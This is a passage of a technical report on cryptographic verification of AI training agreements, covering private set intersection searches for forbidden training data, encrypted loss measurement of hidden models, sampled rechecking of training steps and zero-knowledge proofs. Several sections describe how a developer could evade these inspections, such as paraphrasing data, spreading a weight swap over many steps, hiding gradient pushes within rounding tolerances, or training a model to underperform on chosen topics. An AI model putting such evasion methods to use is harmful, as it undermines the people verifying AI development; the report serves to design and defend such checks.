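At a rate of two in a billion, a forbidden document with a similarity of 0.01 to each of 16 billion training documents would have about 32 false matches. Ordinary duplicate removal can tolerate this because, as *FOLD* (2026) describes, it ends by comparing each pair of candidates more closely and discarding those below a threshold. In a count-only search, nobody sees the candidates, so false matches are included in the total. The parties would have to use longer bands, which miss more of the looser copies, or run the final comparison under MPC.

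*xDup* (2026) describes a system that helps humanitarian organizations find people registered twice. It tested PSI on MinHash keys and found it clearly less accurate than calculating the similarity exactly. The loss of accuracy may be smaller in an inspection, because most training documents are much longer than xDup's records.

Twenty keys per document would turn 16 billion documents into 320 billion items. With a million forbidden documents, the traffic would be about 8 TB. At the laptop's speed per item, the search would take three weeks on one machine or five hours on 100. One near copy could match on as many as 20 keys, so the parties should combine the results for each forbidden document into one yes or no before adding up the total.

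These fingerprints can detect copies with small edits but not deliberate rewrites. If a developer replaced every third word, no three-word shingle would survive and $J$ would be zero. Pasting a forbidden page of 500 words into a document of 5,000 words would lower $J$ to about 0.1, and either setting in the table would almost certainly miss the match. Fingerprinting short passages instead of whole documents would solve the pasting problem but create many more items. Rewriting is harder to deal with, because a language model can paraphrase a whole dataset and keep the information that made it forbidden.

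### Guesses and repeated searches

If the developer gave the inspector its list of hashes, the inspector could hash every page on the public web and find out which ones the developer had used. Messaging apps have a similar problem with phone numbers, which are few enough for someone to hash them all. In *Scaling Mobile Private Contact Discovery to Billions of Users*, Hetz, Schneider and Weinert say that many popular messengers seriously violate users' privacy when they look for a user's contacts, and that PSI is a promising solution.

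With PSI, a party can test only the guesses it enters. But an inspector could fill its list with pages from one newspaper instead of forbidden documents, and learn from the count how much of that newspaper the developer had used. The developer can't see the list, so it needs another assurance of its contents. Two rival inspectors could provide this by counting only the developer's documents that appear on both of their lists. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) reports a three-way count of this kind, with about a million items per party, that took 8 seconds on a local network and used 196 MB of traffic.

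Agreeing on a maximum list length also helps, but a cheating inspector may be able to pack extra items into its lookup table. In the maliciously secure version of their basic protocol, Ling and colleagues have the sender choose a random value at the start, so the receiver can't prepare extra items in advance. Other researchers had also suggested a time limit on the receiver's reply, but Ling and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work because any limit long enough for honest parties would leave time to cheat.

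Repeated searches can reveal individual documents even if each one returns only a count. An inspector who enters one document at a time learns whether each one matches. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) shows how to learn more from fewer searches. Suppose a list of eight items has three matches and the inspector has one search left. Entering four items identifies any of them only if all three matches fall in the same half, so the inspector learns the status of 0.57 items on average. Entering two reveals the status of both whenever the count is 0 or 2, for an average of 0.93. The paper's program works out the best number to enter at each stage, given how many searches remain. The paper also describes an attack on protocols that add random noise to the count.

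A stronger defense is to make the inspector commit to its whole list before the first search and use only that list afterward. Searching the same training set again would then reveal nothing new. The parties could also limit what each search reveals. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) presents protocols that output a single bit, such as whether a collection contains any relevant documents, and the traffic doesn't depend on the size of the collection. But if the inspector can change its list, a bit that shows whether the count exceeds a threshold can still reveal whether the developer used a particular document. The inspector could add well-known pages that the developer has almost certainly used until the count is exactly at the threshold, then test other documents one at a time.

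## Measuring the loss of a hidden model on hidden text

Someone has to run a model to find out how capable it is. In this check, the inspector supplies secret test text, the developer supplies its secret weights, and together they compute the model's average loss on the text. They can reveal the average, or only whether it lies in a range the developer declared beforehand, such as 1.75 to 1.85.

Revealing only a yes or no adds little work. Suppose the text is encrypted under the inspector's key, and the developer has computed the encrypted average loss $L$. The developer adds a random number $r$ and sends the encrypted sum to the inspector. The inspector decrypts it to get $L + r$, and the developer keeps $-r$, so the two numbers are secret shares of $L$. Two MPC comparisons then show whether $L$ is in the range. Even a yes or no reveals something about the model, and *SecDTD* (2026), a two-party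 system for running language models, does not hide its result.

### What the loss shows about training

Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, so a loss too low for the declared compute would be a warning sign. But the effect is small. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula while developing the Chinchilla model, with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens:

$$L \approx 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

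The developer in the earlier example declared $10^{12}$ weights and $10^{13}$ tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.818. If it actually used five times the compute, with weights and tokens increased by the same factor, the predicted loss would be 1.791. The difference is 0.027, so an inspector who can measure the loss only to within 0.05 would miss it. Even a precise measurement would be weak evidence, because better data or a better architecture can lower the loss by as much. The formula also comes from much smaller models and a particular dataset. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces raises the loss per token, so the parties should compare models by loss per character.

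The loss is more informative about particular documents. The inspector can compare the model's loss on forbidden documents with its loss on similar ones written after training ended. If the model predicts the forbidden ones much better, it was probably trained on them or something close to them. This test doesn't depend on the developer's record of its dataset, and it might detect a paraphrased copy that a fingerprint search would miss. But an ordinary loss doesn't prove that the forbidden documents were left out, since a document that appeared once among trillions of tokens may barely affect the model's loss on it.

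The same computation can score a secret multiple-choice test. The parties measure the loss on each possible answer and count how often the correct answer has the lowest loss.

### Encrypted text and a model in the clear

Measuring loss is easier under HE than running a chatbot, because an inspector already has the whole text and the model can process it in one pass. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and the server has to choose each token and feed it back into the model without seeing it. Lim and colleagues consider fully private text generation an open problem. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents what it calls the first system to run this whole loop under CKKS on a GPU server. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, the system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each new token.

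Al Badawi and colleagues found 20 CKKS frameworks that run language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. The slowdown of roughly four orders of magnitude that they report is for this kind of computation. These are some recent results for models near the upper limit, each with 128 encrypted tokens:

| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELLM, paper | Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds |
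| HELLM, talk | Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 seconds |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 134 seconds |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| THOR | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 1,652 seconds |

The HELLM paper is *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* by Park, Park and colleagues (2026), who timed one of the model's 32 layers and multiplied by 32 to get the 85 seconds. The 15 seconds and the comparison with *Cerium* (2025) come from the slides for Park and colleagues' talk on the same work. It is unclear from the slides which model they timed, because the title has Llama-2-7B but one slide has Llama-3-8B with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This matters little, since the paper's times per layer for the two models were within 1% of each other. The last two rows are from *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*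 (2026), which introduced Themis and ran THOR on the same machine.

Eight RTX 5090s running at 40% of their peak speed would process 128 tokens of unencrypted text in about 2.7 milliseconds. HELLM therefore takes about 5,600 times as long, which roughly matches Al Badawi and colleagues' figure.

HELLM gets some of its speed from keeping the numbers inside the model small. Language models occasionally produce very large activations, and a polynomial that must be accurate over a wide range takes longer to evaluate. Park and colleagues spread each large value over many positions by multiplying the activations by a rotation matrix. For example, a rotation can turn $(0, 0, 0, 8)$ into $(4, -4, -4, 4)$, which halves the largest value. A matching change to the next set of weights undoes the rotation, so the model's answers stay the same.

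They also put a few extra tokens before the text to absorb attention that would otherwise create large values. These tokens can change the loss slightly, so the developer should include them when it measures its declared range.

HELLM accepts up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. An inspector could put a public introduction before a secret passage to give the model more context. If the whole text is secret, the input is limited to 128 tokens, so the model's loss will be higher than on a long document. The developer's declared loss range has to be for passages of the same length.

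### Hidden text and hidden weights under MPC

Progress toward running larger models under MPC has stalled. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use MPC, HE or both. The largest ordinary model that any of them ran with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record that SIGMA set in 2024. FLUTE ran a model with 70 billion weights in 2026 but encrypted only part of it.

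Das and colleagues also estimated how three leading MPC systems would perform on a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

| System | Parties | Largest model | Measured time and traffic | Projection for 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Two and a dealer | 13 billion | 38 seconds and 19 GB per pass, plus 419 GB of keys | 384 seconds and 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
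| PUMA (2023) | Three | 7 billion | 164 seconds and 2.1 GB per token | 2.6 hours and 119 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two | 7 billion | 832 seconds and 5.6 GB per token | 13 hours and 43 GB |

All three assume semi-honest parties. SIGMA looks much faster partly because its times leave out the preparation and delivery of the dealer's keys. It also ran on GPUs, while BumbleBee used ordinary processors. The PUMA and BumbleBee figures are for generating one token. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a longer time for PUMA, about five minutes per token. Das and colleagues timed the second token, which leaves out prompt processing.

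For measuring loss, SIGMA's time per pass is the most useful figure. Each pass in its tests covers 128 tokens and could give the loss on all of them, so the traffic is about 0.15 GB per token for the 13-billion-weight model. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.50 times faster, cut traffic by 9% to 16% and made keys 20% to 24% smaller in tests on BERT and GPT-style models. Their system treats the weights as public by default, though they say it also works with secret-shared weights.

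Comparisons between these systems are rough. Das and colleagues checked 1,891 pairs and found only one whose published results were directly comparable, because one system's developers had reimplemented the other. The projections are also uncertain, because a model with 405 billion weights is 31 times larger than any SIGMA has run. Das and colleagues did predict SIGMA's time at 13 billion weights to within 8%, using its results on smaller models.

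### How much text the inspector needs

The developer declares its range for the loss without seeing the test text, so the parties have to agree on a source for the text, such as news articles published after a certain date. The inspector then takes a random sample from that source. The model's average loss on the sample will differ by chance from its average loss on the whole source, and a larger sample reduces the likely difference.

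Loss varies a lot between tokens, because some words are almost certain from the context and others, such as a stranger's surname, are almost impossible to guess. Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma = 2.5$. For a 95% margin of error $m$, the inspector needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

independent tokens, or about 9,600 for a margin of 0.05 and 240,000 for a margin of 0.01. HELLM processes 128 tokens in 15 seconds, so these samples would take 19 minutes and 7.8 hours.

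Tokens from the same text aren't independent, because some texts are harder to predict than others. Suppose the average losses of different texts have a standard deviation of 0.5. Differences between texts then make up $0.5^2/2.5^2$, or 4%, of the total variance. With 128 tokens per text, the inspector needs

$$1 + 127 \times 0.04 \approx 6.1$$

times as many tokens. That comes to 456 texts for the wider margin and about 11,400 for the narrower one.

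HELLM's published times also leave out the model's input and output steps. Lim and colleagues note that existing systems assume the client turns its tokens into vectors before encrypting them. The inspector would need the developer's embedding table to do this, and the table is part of the secret weights. To keep the table secret, the inspector could instead encrypt each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, and the developer would multiply the encrypted list by the table.

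At the output, the model gives a score $z_j$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is

$$\ln\Big(\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - z_{\text{correct}}.$$

With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 128 positions require about 16 million exponentials, close to the number HELLM computes for one attention layer with 4,096 tokens of context. Based on Park and colleagues' times for similar operations, both ends of the model together would add about 6% to the total time, or perhaps 10% to be safe.

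Finding the model's highest-scoring token would take much longer. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.5 seconds to find the highest of 128,256 encrypted scores. Doing that at 128 positions would take over five minutes, so the parties should measure loss instead of how often the highest-scoring token is correct.

Model size makes the biggest difference. Scaling HELLM's time by the number of weights makes Llama 3.1 405B about 58 times slower than the 7-billion-weight model. Das and colleagues project a similar increase, about 50-fold, for NEXUS, another HE system. Each row below adds one correction to the row above:

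| Correction | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 minutes | 7.8 hours |
| Texts of varying difficulty | 1.9 hours | 2.0 days |
| Secret embedding table and loss calculation | 2.1 hours | 2.2 days |
| 405 billion weights | 5 days | 126 days |

These times are for eight GPUs. The texts are independent, so 1,000 GPUs could finish the longest test in about a day. That would take about 24,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of what Meta used to train the model. A real test would need GPUs with more memory, because the weights alone take 810 GB and eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB in total.

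The inspector can reduce the sample by running its own model on the same texts without encryption and subtracting that model's average loss from the hidden model's. Texts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1 between tokens within a text and 0.1 between texts, a margin of 0.01 would take about 680 texts instead of 11,400, and the 126 days would fall to about eight. The developer could declare its range as a difference from the same public model's loss.

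At SIGMA's projected speed, the test with a margin of 0.05 would take about two days under MPC, not counting the loss calculation. But the 456 passes would use 2.2 petabytes of the dealer's keys. Delivering those keys would take 22 days over the 9.4-gigabit link that Das and colleagues assume, or about 12 hours over a 400-gigabit link.

### Private benchmarking with secure hardware

Benchmark developers also want to keep their questions secret. Researchers at Microsoft built TRUCE in 2024 to test models without revealing the questions to the model's owner or the weights to the tester. They found its overhead negligible when it used secure enclaves and tractable when it used cryptography.

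With the 7% overhead that Allen and colleagues reported for an enclave, the smallest test would take well under a second of computing on eight GPUs, compared with 19 minutes for HELLM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested models with up to 70 billion weights, calls enclaves the only pragmatic way to protect language models in use. Cryptography is therefore worth the extra time only when one side won't trust the chip.

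### Errors that accuracy tests miss

Most private inference systems don't compute exactly the same function as the original model. Of the 62 that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the model, 14 change its design and seven reproduce it exactly. The approximations usually have little effect on test scores. Al Badawi and colleagues report that accuracy stays high in models from BERT-Tiny to Llama-3-8B, and in *ELLMo*, Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy loss of between 0 and 1.5% on BERT-Tiny.

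Loss is more sensitive than accuracy to errors in the model's output scores, because accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. If every score is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the loss can be off by up to $2\varepsilon$. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tokens, but a consistent bias doesn't. To guarantee a bias below 0.01, the scores must be accurate to within 0.005. Existing tests rarely check this. *Cerium*, for example, used multiple-choice questions because its limit on the number of tokens ruled out standard benchmarks.

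Computing the loss directly from the scores, as in the formula above, avoids computing tiny probabilities. Lim and colleagues warn that encryption noise can swamp such small values. If the correct token has a probability of one in a million, its loss is 13.8. An error of one in a million in that probability could lower the loss to 13.1, or make the probability zero and the loss infinite.

The parties can estimate the remaining bias by running an open model of similar design both ways on public text. A simulation may be enough for part of this estimate. Park and colleagues wrote one that reproduces five kinds of error in HELLM, including those from bootstrapping and polynomial approximation, without encrypting anything.

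An unusual text can still cause a much larger error. HELLM approximates the SiLU activation function with a polynomial that covers inputs from −16 to 16, or −24 to 24 in some positions, and can be very inaccurate outside that range. The developer wouldn't notice because it can't see the values. If the result is absurd, the inspector will know something went wrong but not which text caused it. Revealing a separate average for each group of texts would let the inspector discard a bad group, but would also disclose more about the model.

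### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. This saves most of the computation when the model runs unencrypted. Under encryption, the developer must not learn which experts the router chose, because the choice depends on the secret text.

The simplest solution is to run every expert on every token and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero, but then the model no longer saves computation by using only some experts for each token. CryptoMoE, a system that combines HE and MPC, has run a model with 16.4 billion weights that uses about 2.8 billion for each token, so running every expert would take about six times as much computation. It instead balances the load between experts so that the number of tokens each one receives doesn't depend on the text.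 But if an expert reaches its quota, some tokens can't go to the expert the original router would have chosen, which may change the loss.

A tiny approximation error can also have a large effect in a mixture-of-experts model, because it can send a token to the wrong expert when two experts have nearly equal scores. Results from an ordinary model may therefore not apply, so the parties need to test the bias on an open mixture-of-experts model.

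### A developer who runs a different model

HELLM and *Cerium* protect the text but, like HE in general, don't stop a developer from running a weaker model or altering the result.

MPC can prevent this if the protocol has malicious security and the parties check the weights against a commitment made during training. Only four of the systems Das and colleagues reviewed have malicious security, compared with 55 that assume semi-honest parties. The four include Mosformer, a three-party system from 2025.

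Under HE, the inspector can repeat part of the computation only if the weights are also encrypted, under a split key. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that whether the weights are encrypted affects the running time. The 126-day estimate assumes unencrypted weights, so this version of the test would take longer.

If the developer already sells access to the model, the inspector has an easier option. The inspector can send some texts to the public service, record the probabilities it returns, and include the same texts in the encrypted test as a separate group. The developer can't tell the groups apart. If the developer runs a weaker model or adds a constant to every result, the average for the known texts won't match the average calculated from the recorded probabilities. This works only if the service returns probabilities and runs the same version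 of the model. It also shows only that the tested model is the one customers use, so a developer could still be hiding a stronger one.

No cryptographic method helps if the developer runs the correct model but has trained it to do badly on certain subjects. Encryption hides a biology question from the developer, but the model still processes the question's content and can answer poorly, as it was trained to do.

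## Rechecking a random sample of training steps

The parties can test whether the developer trained the model by the declared method by rechecking a random sample of training steps. Measuring loss doesn't test this, because it examines only the finished model. The developer first commits to its weights, optimizer state and batch at every step, so that it can't change the record later. The inspector then picks steps at random, and the parties recompute only those.

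### How many steps to check

If a fraction $f$ of the steps are false and the inspector picks $k$ steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the steps are false, rechecking 300 random steps gives a chance of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of catching at least one false step, almost regardless of the run's length.

The developer must not know in advance which steps the inspector will check. In the zero-knowledge design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the inspector chooses a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. The inspector reveals the seed once the developer's record is final, and the seed determines which steps to check. If the developer cannot produce the data for a chosen step, the inspector treats this as a failure and does not pick another step. Otherwise, a developer could hide false steps by withholding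 their records.

Keeping all the records takes a lot of storage. Llama's weights at each of its 1.2 million steps would fill nearly an exabyte. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest dividing the run into windows, each with its own seed, so that the developer can delete a window's data after answering the questions about it.

Sampling works badly when a few steps are decisive. Suppose a developer secretly trains a forbidden model, then uses a single step of its declared run to replace the weights with the forbidden ones. With 300 samples from 1.2 million steps, the inspector has a one in 4,000 chance of picking that step. To have a 95% chance of picking it, the inspector would have to check 95% of the steps.

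A sudden replacement would change the weights far more than an ordinary step, so the inspector could ask for the size of every change and always check the largest. But the developer could spread the replacement over 1,000 steps. The inspector would then have a 22% chance of catching it with 300 samples, and would need about 3,600 for a 95% chance. Sampling also wouldn't expose the kind of dishonest training code described earlier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tests for such code among the problems that still need research.

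Honest developers will sometimes fail the check too, because chips occasionally make undetected errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 300 to 3,000 errors in Llama's training run. If each error spoiled a different step, a sample of 300 steps would include at least one spoiled step between 7% and 54% of the time. The parties need a rule for such cases that doesn't let a developer pass off cheating as hardware errors.

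### One layer on one sequence

A single training step of a frontier model is still too large for MPC on ordinary connections. Llama's largest steps covered 16 million tokens. At the earlier estimate of 46 GB per token, one step would generate about 740 petabytes of traffic, which would take 85 days to send over one 400-gigabit link. The 16,384 links assumed for the full run would reduce that to about eight minutes, but the inspector would need a cluster as large as the developer's.

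A much smaller check covers one layer's computation on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The developer enters the layer's weights, its input from the layer below, and the gradient from the layer above. The parties compute the layer's output and the gradient it passes to the layer below, then compare both with the developer's record.

With the same traffic per value as before, the forward pass takes

$$8{,}192 \times 53{,}248 \times 0.9 \text{ kB} \approx 0.4 \text{ TB}$$

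for activations and

$$8{,}192 \times 128 \times 4{,}096 \times 0.52 \text{ kB} \approx 2.2 \text{ TB}$$

for attention scores. The backward pass brings the total to 3.0 TB. Each party sends half of this, which takes 30 seconds on a 400-gigabit link. The matrix arithmetic would take about 10 seconds on one H100 per party. Under HE, the same check would take one H100 about 45 minutes at the slowdown for inference, or a week at FELID's estimated slowdown for training.

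The layer has 3.2 billion weights, and checking them against a SHA-256 hash can take much longer than the training computation:

| Task | Traffic per party | Time on one 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and attention, forward and backward | 3.0 TB | 30 seconds |
| Products with secret weights | 0.08 TB | 1 second |
| Hashing the weights in a garbled circuit | 72 TB | 24 minutes |
| Hashing the weights with a dealer's triples | 1.1 TB | 11 seconds |
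| Running Adam on every weight in the layer | 80 TB | 13 minutes |

The garbled circuit takes longer than Adam because all its data travels in one direction. The dealer's row excludes the time to produce and deliver more than two trillion one-bit triples. If the developer had made polynomial commitments during training, the parties could use Arc's check instead. Converting the shares would take about six hours with one server per party, or a few minutes with 100 servers per party, at the speed Lycklama and colleagues measured with three parties. The traffic figures all assume semi-honest security. Malicious security could make the check 2 to 10 times slower.

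This check does not cover the update to the weights, which depends on all roughly 2,000 sequences in the batch. The parties can test the update on a random sample of weights instead of running Adam on all of them. A weight's gradient is a sum over all 16 million tokens, and each term is one input to the layer times one gradient coming back. Computing this sum takes about 0.5 GB of traffic per weight, and Adam adds 25 KB. The parties also have to check the 32 million numbers in the sum against the developer's commitments.

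Checking single layers also requires more samples. If 1% of steps are false, each in only one of its 126 layers, a random layer check has a 1 in 12,600 chance of revealing a problem. The inspector would need about 38,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the developer. At 30 seconds each, they would take 13 days on one link. Hashing the weights in a garbled circuit for each check would extend this to 21 months.

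### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Freivalds' test lets the parties check a matrix product that the developer supplies instead of computing it again. Suppose the developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&10\\10&20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inspector picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. It adds three times the first row of the left-hand matrix to five times the second row, which gives $(18, 26)$. Multiplying this by the right-hand matrix gives $(62, 130)$. Combining the rows of the claimed product in the same way also gives $(62, 130)$, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 21 instead of 20 in the claimed product, this last result would be $(62, 135)$ and the claim would fail.

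The developer must commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers. If it knew they were 3 and 5, it could change the second column of the product from $(10, 20)$ to $(15, 17)$ and still pass the check, because $3 \times 15 + 5 \times 17$ is also 130.

For square matrices with $n$ rows, the number of operations grows as $n^2$ for Freivalds' test and as $n^3$ for ordinary multiplication. As *Maverick* (2026) explains, a false product passes the test with a probability of at most one over the number of elements in the field. For one sequence, the largest products in Llama's layer take about 7 trillion multiplications to compute directly and 1.4 billion to check with the test. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on three kinds of chip and found that its relative overhead fell as the matrices grew. On faster chips, the matrices have to be larger before the test saves time, because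 it uses long, thin matrices that leave much of the chip idle.

MPC can use an even cheaper version. To check that $AB = C$, the parties pick two random vectors $r$ and $s$ and test whether

$$(r^{\top}A)(Bs) = r^{\top}Cs.$$

Both $r$ and $s$ are public, so each party can compute its shares of $r^{\top}A$, $Bs$ and $r^{\top}Cs$ locally. The only secret multiplications left are in the dot product of $r^{\top}A$ and $Bs$. With 16,384 entries in each of these vectors, each party sends 262 kilobytes, and neither has to open a masked copy of the weights. But this doesn't help with softmax or the activation functions, which account for most of the 3 TB.

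### GPUs round their results

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs round. Many training runs use BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones together first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, which has the same problem but with smaller errors.

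The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Freivalds' test adds the numbers in a different order from the GPU, so an exact comparison would reject honest results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit integer totals would solve this, but they know of no frontier model pretrained entirely that way.

MPC and CKKS introduce numerical errors of their own. When Xie and colleagues used fixed-point arithmetic to compute the gradient for one training step on film reviews, the result differed by 0.54% from a high-precision calculation. An inspector using their protocol would have to accept differences of at least that size.

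The usual solution is to set a tolerance. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures the typical rounding error of correct products on a device and accepts up to three times that amount. In one test, a corrupted product had an error of 0.00201, above the limit of 0.000606. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical bounds and measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, its protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation and rechecks only that.

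A tolerance lets a cheating developer make changes small enough to fall within it. *Kernel Contracts* altered single entries by different amounts and found that the detection rate depended on the size of the change. Even a small change can matter if the developer repeats it at every step. Suppose a weight's honest gradients are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Over 1.2 million steps, they would typically add up to about 1,100 in either direction. Adding 0.01 at every step would add up to 12,000. In real training, later gradients would counteract the change if it raised the loss, so this method would work best for hidden behavior that hardly affects the loss.

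The inspector can look for such a push by averaging each weight's differences over all the sampled steps. Random rounding errors mostly cancel out, but a steady push remains. With Adam, each weight also needs its own tolerance. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. If the tolerance applied only to the gradient as a whole, a developer could choose the direction in which thousands of weights with tiny gradients moved.

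### Exact rounding under MPC

The parties could avoid tolerances by reproducing the GPU's rounding exactly. This requires a Boolean circuit that lines up the numbers, adds them and rounds the result as the GPU would. By a rough count, multiplying two BF16 numbers and adding the result to a 32-bit total takes about 500 AND gates, or 16 kilobytes in a garbled circuit. Checking one layer on one sequence takes about 55 trillion such operations. That would generate 0.9 exabytes of traffic, which would take about 200 days to send over the same link.

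Rechecking only some of the results takes much less data and time. Each number in the output of a matrix product is a sum of, say, 16,384 terms. Checking one such number exactly would take about 260 MB, so checking 4,605 randomly chosen ones would take 1.2 TB and 24 seconds. If at least 1% of the outputs were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most about one in $10^{20}$. The circuit would also have to add numbers in the same order as the model of GPU used for training.

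In *Secure multiparty computations in floating-point arithmetic*, Guo, Hannun and colleagues (2020) instead split ordinary floating-point numbers into shares. Their method runs fast on standard hardware, but it leaks a small, bounded amount of information about the inputs. They tested it on linear and logistic regression and similar models. The method would not solve the rounding problem, because calculating on shares introduces its own rounding errors.

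### Proofs the developer can make alone

The developer already has every input needed to recheck a training step. The inspector's only secret is its choice of steps, which it reveals before the recheck begins. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore replace the joint computation. The developer runs the step on its own GPUs and proves that the result is correct, so the inspector doesn't need a cluster, a dealer or a fast link.

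Proving a whole training run would still take far too much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. Their design avoids this by sampling both the steps and the results within each step. After the inspector picks a step, the developer reruns it and gives the intermediate values to a program that produces the proof. The program checks those values against the hashes from training, then recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen outputs of each matrix product with the same rounding as the GPU. For attention, it checks only 500 samples per layer because each one takes more computation.

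They estimate the following costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Check | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix product | 20 seconds | $12 |
| Forward or backward pass of one layer | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Forward and backward passes of all 126 layers | 7 hours | $14,000 |

An inspector could make about 10,600 checks for $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. Most of these would check single products, and only ten would check full training steps.

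But the full-step estimate assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens, while Llama's largest steps had 16 million. Proving a single weight's gradient requires adding up contributions from every token in the batch. At the same sampling rate, a proof for one of Llama's largest steps would take over 200 times as much work and cost about $3 million. The inspector could reduce the work by also sampling parts of the batch, but would then be more likely to miss a false contribution.

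The design can check a compute cap with far fewer proofs. If the developer's model is wider than declared, its weights won't match the declared shape, and the first check of them will fail. Extra steps show up as extra messages on the monitored network. If the developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps will use unlisted text, so seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding some. If it trains on ten times as much, two checks give the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total cost at $15,000 to $25,000.

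### The overhead during training

The developer also has to train in a way that makes these proofs possible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of that comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. In the tests mentioned earlier, this overhead grew with the length of the sequences:

| Tokens in a sequence | Slowdown |
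|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 8.2% |

Llama's final training stages used sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, so the overhead there could be well above 10%. These tests also left out tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the work of each layer. With Nvidia's standard software, adding numbers in a fixed order cut the speed of communication between these GPUs by 64% to 89% on large messages. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect much of the delay to overlap with other work and propose writing special software to remove the rest.

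The hashing overhead and the GPU time for all the proofs are estimates. The GPU times assume that checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints (the small equations that a proof system works with), but the true number could be from 50 to 150. They also assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which may be optimistic for this kind of arithmetic.

The riskiest part is the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model using the GPU's own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million weights, and they would have to redesign the protocol if that were impossible. In June 2026 they estimated that the work would take 36 months, until mid-2029, depending on progress on 13 open problems.

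Existing systems prove much less, and they work with integers or fixed-point numbers instead of the GPU's arithmetic:

| System | What it proves | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter training on a model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLM | One forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
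| zkLLMPoT | The loss of a model with 13 billion weights on a given text | 131 seconds, main operations only |

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer proves the finished model's loss on a test text instead of proving the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights before the inspector chooses the text. The time needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove, and the inspector could check the proof in under half a second. But the proof shows only how the finished model performs, so the inspector cannot use it to check whether the developer followed its declared method.

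### When the inspector has secrets too

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer sees the test text after committing to its weights. This is fine for recent news articles, because the developer can no longer change the model in response. The inspector needs MPC or HE for such a test only if it wants to reuse the articles on a later model. It also needs one of them if the text itself is dangerous, as in a test of knowledge about biological weapons.

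The parties still need a joint protocol to search for documents on a secret list, to compare a leaked model without revealing it, or to add up several developers' secret compute totals.

Some inspections could combine zero-knowledge proofs with MPC. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design can prove what share of the training text a public classifier flags, but a developer who can examine the classifier could rewrite its documents to get past it. If the inspector keeps the classifier secret, the developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a sampled batch was part of the run, and the parties can then run the classifier on that batch under MPC.
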